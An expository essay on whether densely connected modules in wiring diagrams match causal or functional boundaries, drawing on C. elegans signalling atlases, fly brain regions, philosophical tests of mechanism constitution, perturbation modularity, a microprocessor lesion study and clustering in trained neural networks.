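In 2023, Francesco Randi, Anuj Sharma, Sophie Dvali and Andrew Leifer published *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, which reports an intervention on almost every neuron in the worm's head. They used worms with two genetic modifications. One made neurons respond to light, so the researchers could activate a single neuron by aiming a beam at it. The other made neurons glow more brightly as their calcium levels rose, which happens when they become active. By activating one neuron and watching the others, they measured the effect of one neuron on another for more than 23,000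 pairs, about two-thirds of the possible pairs among 188 head neurons, counting each direction separately.

The measured responses differed from those the researchers had predicted from the wiring. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues then asked whether the two networks at least have the same modules, in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; published in *PRX Life* in 2025).

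Dvali and colleagues built two graphs with the same 188 neurons as nodes. The wiring graph has 3,250 edges, each running from one neuron to another if any of four maps shows a synapse between them. The signalling graph has 1,151 edges, each running from one neuron to another if activating the first produced a statistically reliable response in the second, by any route. They divided both graphs with a stochastic block model and found 20 groups in the wiring but only six in the signalling.

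The six groups were mostly not combinations of the 20. Of the 120 possible pairings of a wiring group with a signalling group, only seven shared significantly more neurons than expected by chance.

The researchers measured the overall agreement with the adjusted Rand score, which is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.105. The published lists of members contain 1,059 pairs of neurons that share a wiring group. Of these, 391 also share a signalling group, about twice the roughly 190 expected by chance. The other pairs, almost two-thirds of the total, are in different signalling groups.

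The score could not have reached 1, because the wiring division has 20 groups and the signalling division has six. If each signalling group had consisted of several whole wiring groups, the score would have been about 0.45. But the difference in the number of groups doesn't explain the low score. When Dvali and colleagues forced both networks into six groups, the score fell to 0.002, and with 20 groups in each it was 0.014.

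### The pharynx, and a pathway the wiring splits

The main exception is the pharynx. All 20 of its neurons form a single group in the wiring, and 15 of them are in one signalling group of 17. The pharynx accounts for much of the agreement between the two networks. If we remove its 20 neurons from the published lists, the adjusted Rand score for the remaining 168 drops to about 0.06.

Dvali and colleagues attribute this match to the isolation of the pharynx, which has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Biologists have long thought that the pharynx controls feeding largely by itself. Its group also remained when the researchers changed the rules for including edges. The pharynx is therefore the best candidate in the worm for a module that both wiring and causal effects support.

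But the pharynx is much less isolated in the signalling network. Activating its neurons affects many neurons elsewhere, and it has more outgoing than incoming edges. Dvali and colleagues suggest that it may broadcast information about food to the rest of the worm. The set of neurons grouped into the pharynx is fairly similar in the two networks, but because the wiring makes it look more isolated, someone relying on the wiring would overestimate their ability to alter the pharynx without affecting anything else.

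The largest signalling group, with 47 neurons, shows how the networks differ elsewhere. It contains many of the sensory neurons that detect chemicals and nearly all the interneurons that control crawling. The wiring division separates these sensory neurons from these interneurons. Dvali and colleagues think the signalling group may contain a pathway from sensation to movement. Neurons at opposite ends of such a pathway might have few direct connections but still affect each other, or affect the same other neurons.

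Left-right pairs are also grouped together less often in the signalling network than in the wiring. A pair was 38 times more likely to share a group than to be split in the wiring, but only twice as likely in the signalling network. AVBL and AVBR, for example, share a wiring group but not a signalling group. These causal measurements therefore support the symmetry rule that Sohn and colleagues used less strongly than the wiring does, although noise may explain some of the splits.

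### Why signals don't follow the wiring groups

Dvali and colleagues offer three explanations for the mismatch. One is that signals travel through chains of neurons. If neuron A connects to B and B connects to C, activating A may produce a response in C even without a direct connection between them. Effects can also return through loops. A group with few direct connections to its neighbours may therefore still affect much of the network.

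Another is signalling outside synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues tested this by repeating the atlas measurements in mutant worms that have difficulty releasing neuropeptides. Some responses depended on neuropeptide release, including fast ones between neurons that have no direct connection. No analysis of the synaptic map could have found these routes.

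The third is that some synapses may have little or no effect. The receiving cell may lack the necessary receptors, or have them only at certain times. An edge in the wiring graph shows that two cells have a synapse, which is weaker evidence of an effect than a measured response.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the mismatch each explanation accounts for, and some of the mismatch probably comes from the measurements. Calcium imaging misses weak responses and detects inhibition poorly. Researchers activated or observed some neurons more often than others, and neurons with more observations tended to have more signalling edges (r = 0.71). An untested pair has no edge, just like a pair that showed no response. Both graphs also ignore connection strength, and Dvali and colleagues acknowledge that weighted versions might be more alike.

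I would expect better data to raise the score somewhat, but probably not to make the modules match.

 Chains of neurons and neuropeptides would still carry signals across the boundaries of the wiring groups.

### Whether the signalling modules depend on a setting

The block model determines the number of groups without a resolution parameter, so in that respect the six signalling groups depend less on the analyst than groups found by tuning γ.

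The analyst must still decide what counts as a response. Dvali and colleagues set their statistical cut-off so that about 5% of the edges would be false positives. When they relaxed it to 18%, the signalling network became almost three times as dense but still had six groups. The wiring was more sensitive to the choice of threshold, and went from 20 groups to 16 when each edge had to average at least 1.25 synapses, instead of counting any synapse in any map. In each of these comparisons, the wiring had more groups than the signalling network, and the pharynx matched between the two.

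The number of groups can be stable while their membership varies. The algorithm samples many possible divisions, and some neurons moved between groups from one sample to the next. The researchers assigned each neuron to the group in which it appeared most often, so the published list is a consensus. The method also produces a hierarchy, in which the six groups merge at higher levels until a single group contains every neuron. Dvali and colleagues based their main comparison on the lowest level, which has the most groups.

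### Two regions of the fly brain

The fruit fly has a far larger brain than the worm, and researchers have often studied it with coarser nodes. In *Optimized connectome architecture for sensory-motor integration*, Worrell, Rumschlag and colleagues (2017) used a graph of 49 regions, based on images of 12,995 neurons. To find modules, they ran the Louvain algorithm 250 times at each of 31 values of the resolution parameter between 0.5 and 2. They chose 1.05, where the real network's average Q most exceeded that of randomised networks.

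The algorithm found five modules: one for smell, one for hearing and mechanical sensation, one for preparing movement, and one for vision on each side. Chi-Tin Shih and colleagues had earlier found almost the same division in the same network. The only difference was that the algorithm now placed the left and right optic tubercles with hearing, whereas the earlier study had placed them with vision. Worrell and colleagues moved both regions by hand into the visual modules to make the two studies easier to compare.

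The researchers reported the change, which affected only two of the 49 regions. It also makes biological sense, because the optic tubercles handle visual information. But the researchers made the final division agree with the earlier one on where these two regions belong, so that agreement isn't independent support for the earlier placement. The algorithm's original result may even have been informative. If the tubercles have strong connections to both modules, they may not belong exclusively to either.

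The reassignment mattered little for the paper's main finding, that simulated signals spread faster from sensory regions to motor regions than to other regions, because that comparison doesn't use the modules. The reassignment could have slightly affected the paper's comparisons of signals within and between modules.

Betzel (2020), in *Community detection in network neuroscience*, writes that users must make a series of difficult decisions when searching for modules, including which algorithm and null model to use. He regards this partly as an advantage, since different research questions may call for different choices. That reasoning makes it harder to defend adjusting a division to match an earlier one, unless the research question gives a reason to do so.

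### Why dense wiring might track function

Despite these problems, densely connected groups in animals do match known functions better than chance. Betzel lists several possible benefits: the groups can specialise, limit the spread of damage, and need less material and energy for long connections. They may also make it easier for one function to evolve without disrupting others. Two well-known simulations tested whether such pressures can produce modules.

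In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small circuits of logic gates on a computer. They repeatedly selected the circuits that came closest to a goal and copied them with random changes. One goal was for a circuit with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, to turn its output on when exactly one of X and Y was on *and* exactly one of Z and W was on. A second goal replaced that *and* with *or*.

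When the goal stayed the same, evolution produced circuits that worked but had no clear modules. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the two goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed one part that compared X with Y, another that compared Z with W, and a third that combined the results. Such a circuit can adapt to the new goal with a small change to the third part, while a circuit without modules may need changes throughout. They found a similar effect in simple neural networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right of an artificial retina.

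Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson proposed a cause that doesn't require changing goals. For *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, published in 2013, they evolved networks on a similar retina task with four pixels on each side. The goal never changed. They selected some networks only for performance, and others for both performance and low connection costs. (Other researchers have since added such costs to the training of artificial networks.)

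After 25,000 generations, the networks with connection costs had a typical Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those without. The researchers split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q. This separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56% of the runs with connection costs, and in none of the runs without them. The networks evolved with connection costs also adapted faster to new tasks.

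Together, the simulations make it plausible that evolution would produce dense groups with distinct functions, but they don't show that either pressure shaped the worm or the fly. The tasks were designed with two separate halves, yet the densest groups failed to separate the halves in 44% of the runs with connection costs. Real nervous systems rarely have such a clean division of labour. In the worm, Emmons found that each muscle cell in the body wall receives chemical synapses from about ten neurons on average, and that these neurons belong to many communities. The pharynx, which has its own muscles and its own function, is closer to the simulated tasks.

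Dense groups may also form simply because neurons connect more often to their neighbours, since shorter connections need less material and energy. Onuchin and colleagues compared their groups with two maps of which nerve fibres touch each other in the worm's head. The agreement was 0.51 for one map and 0.47 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Neurons that work together may have evolved to lie side by side, so this overlap doesn't rule out a functional explanation. Betzel describes null models that preserve the approximate length of connections, which could help to separate the effects of proximity from those of function.

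## What would make a boundary causal

In the worm, the groups in the wiring mostly did not match the groups that researchers found by activating neurons. Learning which parts produce a behaviour requires intervening on them. It is less obvious which interventions, and which results, would show that a part belongs inside or outside a boundary. Philosophers of science have argued about this for almost two decades, mostly using examples from biology.

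### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed the best-known test, mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if three conditions hold:

1. The part lies within the thing that behaves.
2. Some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour.
3. Some change to the behaviour changes the part's activity.

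In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich use the example of a worm that backs up when something touches its head. The neurons ALML and ALMR detect the touch, and other neurons pass the signal on to motor neurons, which drive the muscles. To test the second condition, an experimenter can disable ALML and see whether the worm still backs up when touched, or pass a current into ALML and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. Destroying the interneuron AVD was an experiment of this kind. To test the third condition, the experimenter taps the worm's head and records from ALML while the worm backs up.

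Requiring both kinds of change should exclude by-products and background conditions. Blood flow to parts of the brain rises when a person performs a mental task, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing it, so Craver's book excludes blood flow from the mechanism. A beating heart is a background condition for completing a word from its first few letters. Nobody could do this without one, but it is not part of the mechanism.

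The boundary then encloses every part that passes the test. Craver was less clear about what puts a part outside. His explicit rule is that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of change has any effect. If only one kind has an effect, Craver and colleagues call the case indeterminate. Blood flow is such a case, although Craver's book excludes it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) point out in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the book needs the test to exclude parts as well as include them, because it judges an explanation by whether it lists all and only the relevant parts.

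### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

The third condition requires changing the behaviour itself. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can do this in the way the test requires.

Craver took his definition of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether X affects Y, an experimenter must change X in a way that can affect Y only through X. For example, giving someone an infection would be a bad way to test whether fever causes a rash, because the infection might cause the rash directly.

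Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the Mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The folding consists of these events, so nothing can change the folding without changing at least one of them. Suppose a touch changes both the folding and the release of potassium. There are three possibilities:

- The touch causes the folding, which causes the release.
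- The touch causes the release, which causes the folding.
- The touch causes each of them separately.

In the first two, a whole causes its own part or a part causes its whole. Most philosophers in this debate reject both because they think a cause and its effect must be distinct. The third is like the infection and doesn't count as an intervention on the folding. The same reasoning applies to every other cause of the folding and to every other mechanism.

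On this objection, no part can pass the test. If passing is necessary for a part to belong to a mechanism, then no mechanism has any parts. If passing is only sufficient, mechanisms may still have parts, but the test never identifies them. The objection doesn't apply to experiments that intervene on parts, since researchers can change a part without changing the behaviour.

The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts that wholes and parts cause each other. His view implies instantaneous causal loops between a whole and each of its parts, which most others in the debate find harder to believe than the objection.

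### Parts between an input and an output

Craver and colleagues replied in 2021 that the experimenter taps the worm's head rather than intervening on its backing up as a whole. On their account, the tap starts a process that ends with the worm moving backwards, and ALML acts in between. The tap is not part of ALML's activity, so it can cause that activity in the ordinary way.

A part then belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. Four conditions are together enough to show this:

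1. If the experimenter taps the head while blocking ALML, the worm does not back up, or backs up differently.
2. If the experimenter stimulates ALML, the worm backs up.
3. When a tap makes the worm back up, ALML is active too.
4. The activity that the experimenter blocks or produces is of the same kind as the activity that follows a tap, and overlaps with it in strength.

The fourth condition is new. A tap might make a neuron fire in bursts, but the experimenter might stimulate it with a steady 80 pulses a second. If the worm turns, that shows what steady firing does, but not what bursts do. The strength of the stimulation matters too, because brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster but never kills it, while overstimulating it can. Researchers who ablate parts of trained networks to test circuits face a similar problem when they replace an activation with a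 value the network would never produce.

These conditions can place a part inside the boundary but can't rule one out, because genuine parts can fail them. A person with two healthy kidneys can lose one without any change in the concentration of the blood, because the other takes over. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails for a different reason. Removing it stops the bicycle, but it can't be stimulated to make the bicycle move, and pedalling doesn't change it. Craver and colleagues count both as parts and say that researchers need other evidence to identify them.

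The choice of input and output also determines where the mechanism starts and stops. If the input is a tap on the head, ALML is inside the mechanism. If someone instead asks how ALML's firing makes the worm back up, the firing is the input and lies outside the mechanism, although nothing about the worm has changed.

### Baumgartner and Casini's alternative

Baumgartner and Casini agree that the new account avoids impossible interventions, but object that it reduces finding a mechanism's parts to finding the steps in a causal chain. Craver had promised a separate, non-causal kind of explanation in his book. Losing that kind of explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to locate a boundary.

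Their objection about exclusion is more serious for that purpose. A researcher who lists twelve neurons as the mechanism for backing up can use the four conditions to justify including each one, but not to exclude a thirteenth.

They also argue that a part can meet all four conditions without ever carrying an effect from the input to the output. Their example is an abstract network with three background conditions. In a worm, it might work as follows. Suppose a tap can also make the worm back up by a second route that bypasses neuron N:

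- In a hungry worm, N is always active, and backing up requires both N and the second route. Blocking N therefore stops the response.
- In a cold worm, stimulating N is enough to make the worm back up.
- In a well-fed worm, a tap activates N, but only the second route affects whether the worm backs up.

Each experiment succeeds in one of these worms, but the tap doesn't make any of them back up through N. To discover this, an experimenter would have to keep the worm's condition constant, block the second route, and check whether a tap still has any effect.

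Baumgartner and Casini base their own theory, No De-Coupling, on the fact that caused the trouble for mutual manipulability. Whatever makes a Mimosa leaf fold also changes something among the leaf's parts, and they use this unbreakable link to define what the relevant parts are. A set of parts constitutes the folding if:

- each part lies within the folding in space and time;
- every cause of the folding that the analysis includes also causes a change in at least one member of the set;
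- this would no longer be true if the set lost any of its members;
- adding further causes of the folding to the analysis never breaks the link.

A part belongs to the mechanism if and only if it is in at least one such set. Both kidneys therefore belong, but the bracket does not, because, according to Baumgartner and Casini, it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement.

Researchers can support the last condition but not prove it, because someone may always discover another cause. If a new treatment made the leaf fold without changing any member of a proposed set, that set would be wrong, though some of its members might belong to another set. The first condition requires the analyst to know where the whole begins and ends. This is easy for a leaf or a bicycle but harder for a behaviour of a neural network, where finding the extent of the relevant activity may be the problem the analyst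 set out to solve.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, criticises the 2021 account on different grounds. He argues that if parts are only steps in a causal chain, a mechanism with several levels collapses into a chain of events at some lowest level, and there may be no such level. He also rejects a criterion that Baumgartner, Casini and Beate Krickel proposed in 2020, partly because it doesn't work for mechanisms whose parts act in parallel. In his view, experiments directly reveal only causal relations, so to work out what is part of what, researchers have to combine these relations with information about where and when things happen.

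The bracket is a useful test of how much of this dispute is about the world. Both sides can agree that the behaviour in question is turning pedalling into motion, and that the bicycle won't go without its bracket. One side still counts the bracket as part of the mechanism and the other doesn't, because they disagree about whether a mechanism includes the fixed structures it needs. A mechanic listing what could break would include the bracket, while someone tracing what changes when the rider pedals would leave it out.

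### How the choice of function affects parts and levels

All of these tests start from a behaviour someone has chosen. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* illustrates the effect of this choice with the heart. The ancient physician Galen thought the heart kept clean blood apart from blood carrying waste, so he regarded the wall down its middle as a filter. William Harvey saw the heart as a pump, so he treated its muscles as the important parts. Someone investigating the sound a heart makes, or the heat it gives off, would pick out different features again.

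Some philosophers think an organ has a function regardless of anyone's interests. That function might be whatever the organ did that helped its owner's ancestors survive. Function perspectivalists, including Craver, think functions depend on what we want to explain. In their view, the heart's causal effects are real, but nothing in the heart makes pumping its true function.

Many perspectivalists want to combine this with the realism about mechanisms that Kaiser describes, in which the chosen phenomenon fixes the boundary. They also take a mechanism's levels to be a matter of fact, with neurons made up of molecules, for example, and networks made up of neurons. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* presents an argument that the levels can't be objective if the functions aren't:

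1. Choosing a function determines which causal interactions matter.
2. On the standard view, causes act only between things at the same level, so things that interact in these ways must share a level.
3. The levels above and below follow from that one.
4. Choosing a different function can therefore produce different levels.

The paper's example is a pair of neurons. In ordinary synaptic transmission, one neuron releases a chemical that affects the other, so the two interact and are at the same level. But neurons can also affect each other through ephaptic coupling, in which a group of neurons jointly produces an electric field that alters the timing of a target neuron's firing. The field and the target interact, so they share a level, and the neurons that produce the field are one level below. If one neuron in the pair helps produce a field that acts on the other, the two are at the same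 level in synaptic transmission but at different levels in ephaptic coupling. Both effects are real. In one experiment that the paper describes, slow waves of activity crossed a cut in a piece of hippocampus, where synapses could not have carried them.

A realist can reply that synaptic transmission and ephaptic coupling are two phenomena with two mechanisms, and that each mechanism has definite parts once we say which one we mean. I think this reply succeeds for parts, and the paper grants that perspectivalism leaves causal interactions and part-whole relations untouched. But the argument does count against the idea that one set of levels suits every explanation of the same tissue. Someone defending such levels could say that evolution selected synapses for passing signals and did not select ephaptic coupling, but they would then need an account of functions that doesn't depend on our interests.

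Disagreements like the one over the bracket are harder for the realist, because they remain after everyone has agreed on the behaviour.

### Grouping variables by how far disturbances spread

Philosophers' tests usually assess one candidate part at a time. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*, instead divide a whole system at once, without specifying a behaviour. They look for groups in which a disturbance spreads quickly among the members but slowly to the rest of the system.

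They run the system twice from the same starting state, once with a small disturbance and once without, and measure how much the two runs differ after a time t. For each group S, let y_S(t) be the size of the difference inside the group divided by its size in the whole system. The perturbation modularity of a division is:

Q(t) = average of [sum over groups of y_S(0) × y_S(t)] − sum over groups of [average y_S(0) × average y_S(t)]

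The averages are over all the disturbances the analyst tries. The first term is large if disturbances stay in the groups where they began. The second term is the value we would expect if a disturbance's starting point had no effect on where it ended up. It corrects for large groups containing more of any disturbance.

For example, suppose a system has four variables in two pairs, A with B and C with D. At each step, a variable keeps 80% of any disturbance, passes 18% to its partner, and 1% to each of the other two. We disturb each variable in turn and measure the size of the disturbance by adding up the variables' differences from their undisturbed values.

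If A is grouped with B and C with D, then after one step 98% of a disturbance is still in the pair where it started, so the first term is 0.98. On average, each pair contains half of the disturbance before and after the step, so the second term is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and Q is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a Q of only 0.31. But putting each variable in its own group gives 0.55, which is higher than either pairing.

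| Steps | Four separate variables | Two pairs of partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

From the second step on, the pairs have the higher score. By the hundredth step, the disturbance has spread almost evenly and neither division means much. The time scale acts as a resolution parameter, like the waiting time in Simon's building.

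If the analyst has no time scale in mind, Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest trying many and looking for divisions that stay the same over a range of them. They tested this on 80 variables linked in eight groups of ten, with the groups linked more weakly into four pairs, and the pairs more weakly still into two halves. The system was chaotic, and the variables were largely uncorrelated over 10,000 steps, so a search for shared activity would have found little. Their method recovered the eight groups, the four pairs and the two halves, each over its own range of time scales. Beyond about 50 steps, the algorithm still returned the best divisions it found, but these reflected only random fluctuations.

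Looking for divisions that last over a wide range of time scales is better than choosing the resolution parameter γ by eye. Such divisions depend little on the exact value of the time scale t, and the system determines where each range begins and ends. When several ranges are stable, the analyst must still decide which is relevant, based on how quickly the effects of interest happen.

The division also depends on the system's state. In another simulation, 100 variables formed a ring with connections of equal strength, so the wiring contained no modules. When the connections were weak, the ring still developed regions that trapped disturbances. Variables 1 to about 40 had formed such regions after about 2,000 steps, while the others took nearly 7,000. When the connections were stronger and the variables more chaotic, disturbances spread freely and no stable division appeared, although a wiring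 diagram would have looked the same.

Finally, the analyst has to choose the disturbances. Disturbing many variables at once reveals larger modules than disturbing one at a time. Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend disturbances that the system would normally encounter, or small changes to single variables as a neutral option. They also show that, with sizes measured as in our example, their score equals the ordinary modularity score of a graph whose edges record the effects of each disturbance. They maximised it with the Louvain algorithm, so many other divisions could still score almost as high as the one it finds.

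The method needs two runs that differ only in the disturbance. That is easy with a simulation or a trained network, but an animal's nervous system never returns to exactly the same state. The worm's signalling modules come from averaged responses to disturbing single neurons, which is about as close to matched runs as researchers can get in an animal.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

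Methods like these would be easier to judge on a system whose real parts we already know. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

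Engineers designed this processor, so there is little dispute about its modules. Registers store small numbers, a decoder interprets instructions, and an arithmetic unit does calculations. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A neuroscientist with these results might mistakenly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

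The processor has no transistors designed specifically for *Donkey Kong*. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program could use. The games differ in the instructions the processor reads from memory, and one game may depend on an operation that the other two can start without.

A transistor that *Donkey Kong* needs is part of the mechanism that runs it, but so are the 1,560 transistors that all three games need. A transistor looks special to *Donkey Kong* because the other two games don't need it, so the result depends on which games the researchers tried. Adding a fourth game could shorten the list of transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needs but could never lengthen it. Transistors that form a module for one game would have to do something specific to that game, and removing transistors can't by itself show that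 any of them do.

The 1,565 transistors with no effect are also hard to interpret. Some may do nothing in these games, and others may have backups. Some may matter only later in a game, since the test was whether the game started.

Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, perhaps by making the processor repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. If the behaviour tested were addition, the important transistors should include those of the adder, which is a module in the processor's design. If the behaviour is badly chosen, an experiment can accurately describe every part's effect without revealing any of the system's natural groups.

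An analysis of the wiring did somewhat better. An earlier study had used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into types by how they connect, as researchers try to infer types of neurons from a wiring map. One type contained transistors that hold stored values. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The transistors in these types do different things, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. But the types group transistors with similar roles wherever they are, and an adder or a register needs transistors with different roles working together. Jonas and Kording conclude that the results came nowhere near explaining how the processor works.

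Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is unlike a brain. Brains are noisier, more redundant and more robust, and parts of a large mammal's brain are far more specialised than parts of this chip. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neurons, and it behaves the same way every time. Researchers can also remove any part of it cleanly, whereas in a brain other regions may take over from a damaged one.

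That answer works for noise and access but not for specialisation. A general-purpose processor is built to run any program on the same hardware, so it shouldn't be expected to have a part for each game. Some brain regions do have particular jobs, and damage to them may be a better guide to function than damage to a transistor. Jonas and Kording allow that removing something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. The processor is therefore good evidence that removals can point to a specialised part where none exists, even when the experimenter has complete access and no noise, but weak evidence about how often they mislead in brains.

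## Clusters of neurons in trained networks

A trained network's files contain its complete wiring diagram, so researchers can search it for densely connected groups of neurons, as others did with the worm, with no risk that a microscope missed some synapses. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes an early attempt on small image classifiers. Filan, Casper and colleagues repeated the work on more kinds of network in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which replaced the earlier paper.

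### Turning weights into a graph

The nodes of their graph are neurons, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges join neurons in neighbouring layers, and each edge is weighted by the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a connection of −2 counts as much as one of +2. The graph leaves out the biases. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places.

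Both studies score a division by its normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight of edges leaving the group / total degree of the group)

A lower n-cut is better. For the two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has one edge leaving it and a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Moving a node at one end of the joining edge into the other triangle's group raises the n-cut to 0.70. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, which is one-seventh for the triangles.

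A spectral algorithm searches for a division with a low n-cut, but the analyst must choose the number of groups, which Filan and colleagues set at 12. As a null model, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and ran the same search on each shuffled copy. Shuffling keeps each layer's set of weights but, unlike the null model behind Q, does not preserve each neuron's degree. A network may therefore differ from its shuffled copies simply because training has concentrated large weights on certain neurons.

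### Results by dataset

The researchers used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They also pruned some networks, removing 90% of the weights in a final stage of training. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind.

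| Network and data | Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | pruned | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | dropout, pruned | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
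| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | neither | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks are clearly more clustered than their shuffled copies, but not by much. In the pruned MNIST networks without dropout, about 74% of a typical group's edge weight leaves the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls such networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Six published ImageNet networks were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, though some of the differences were small. Inception-V3, for example, scored 2.91 against an average of 2.94 for its shuffled copies, where a lower score means more clustering.

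The CIFAR-10 networks trained with neither dropout nor pruning were far less clusterable than their shuffles. The earlier study found something similar in fully connected networks trained on downsized grayscale versions of the same images. Without dropout, five of the ten networks were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles, and only one was more clusterable than all of them. With dropout, nine of the ten were more clusterable than every shuffle. One possible reason the shuffles can be more clusterable than the trained network is that a few very large weights, scattered at random, can connect small groups of neurons that have only weak connections to the rest. In the trained network, the large weights may meet at the same neurons, which then connect everything.

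The number of groups also affects the result. The pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks gave much the same result with 4, 7 or 10 groups as with 12, but with two groups, none of 40 networks did better than its shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues also had to use their own judgement, in addition to the n-cut measure, to decide whether to accept some of the scores. A few networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks until the scores rose, because they reasonably felt that the low scores misrepresented the bulk of each network.

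### What the clusters have to do with function

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they put two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to report the last digit of their sum. A network could process each half separately before combining the results. After pruning, these networks scored 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled versions. The gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04, when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it.

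However, the researchers also trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which have no sub-tasks to divide among groups of neurons. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average score of 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. That gap is slightly larger than the one for real digits without dropout. Networks trained on 60,000 random images, too many to memorise, were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Clusters therefore seem to accompany learning, whether or not the task has parts.

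The 2020 study also intervened on the clusters. The researchers divided a Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters, cut off the incoming weights to the part of each cluster that lay in one layer, and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they did the same to 100 random sets of the same number of neurons from that layer. Cutting off some parts lowered accuracy by over a percentage point, more than cutting off any of the random sets did. Many other parts were tiny or made little difference.

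This is some evidence that the clusters matter, but the test measured only overall accuracy, so it could not distinguish a cluster that helps with every kind of clothing from one that only recognises shoes. The paper warns that the test gives almost no understanding of what any particular module does.

### Grouping neurons by their causes or by their effects

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped neurons by how similarly they function rather than by their weights. This similarity can be measured upstream, by comparing what drives two neurons, or downstream, by comparing what they affect.

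Suppose a layer has four neurons. A and B respond only to the left half of an image, while C and D respond only to the right half. A and C affect only the network's first output, and B and D affect only the second. An upstream measure groups A with B and C with D, while a downstream measure groups A with C and B with D, and neither measure is mistaken.

A graph of the weights doesn't determine whether A belongs with B or with C. If we treat each half of the image as one input and make all the weights equal, the two inputs, four neurons and two outputs form a ring of eight nodes. Four ways of cutting the ring in two tie for the lowest n-cut, 0.5, and two of these keep A with B while two keep A with C.

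Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST and kept the 249 that were at least 80% accurate. They compared pairs of neurons using four measures, each in a raw and a rescaled form. The two upstream measures show whether the neurons' activations vary together across images and whether changes to the same pixels affect both neurons. The two downstream measures show whether small changes to the two neurons affect the outputs in similar ways and whether one neuron's effect on the network's error depends on the other's activity. For each of the eight versions, the researchers divided every hidden layer into the groups that gave the highest Q they could find.

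Groups from two upstream measures usually agreed well, as did groups from two downstream measures, but upstream groups had little in common with downstream ones. The same mismatch appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. So these networks did not learn to group neurons so that those with the same causes also had the same effects.

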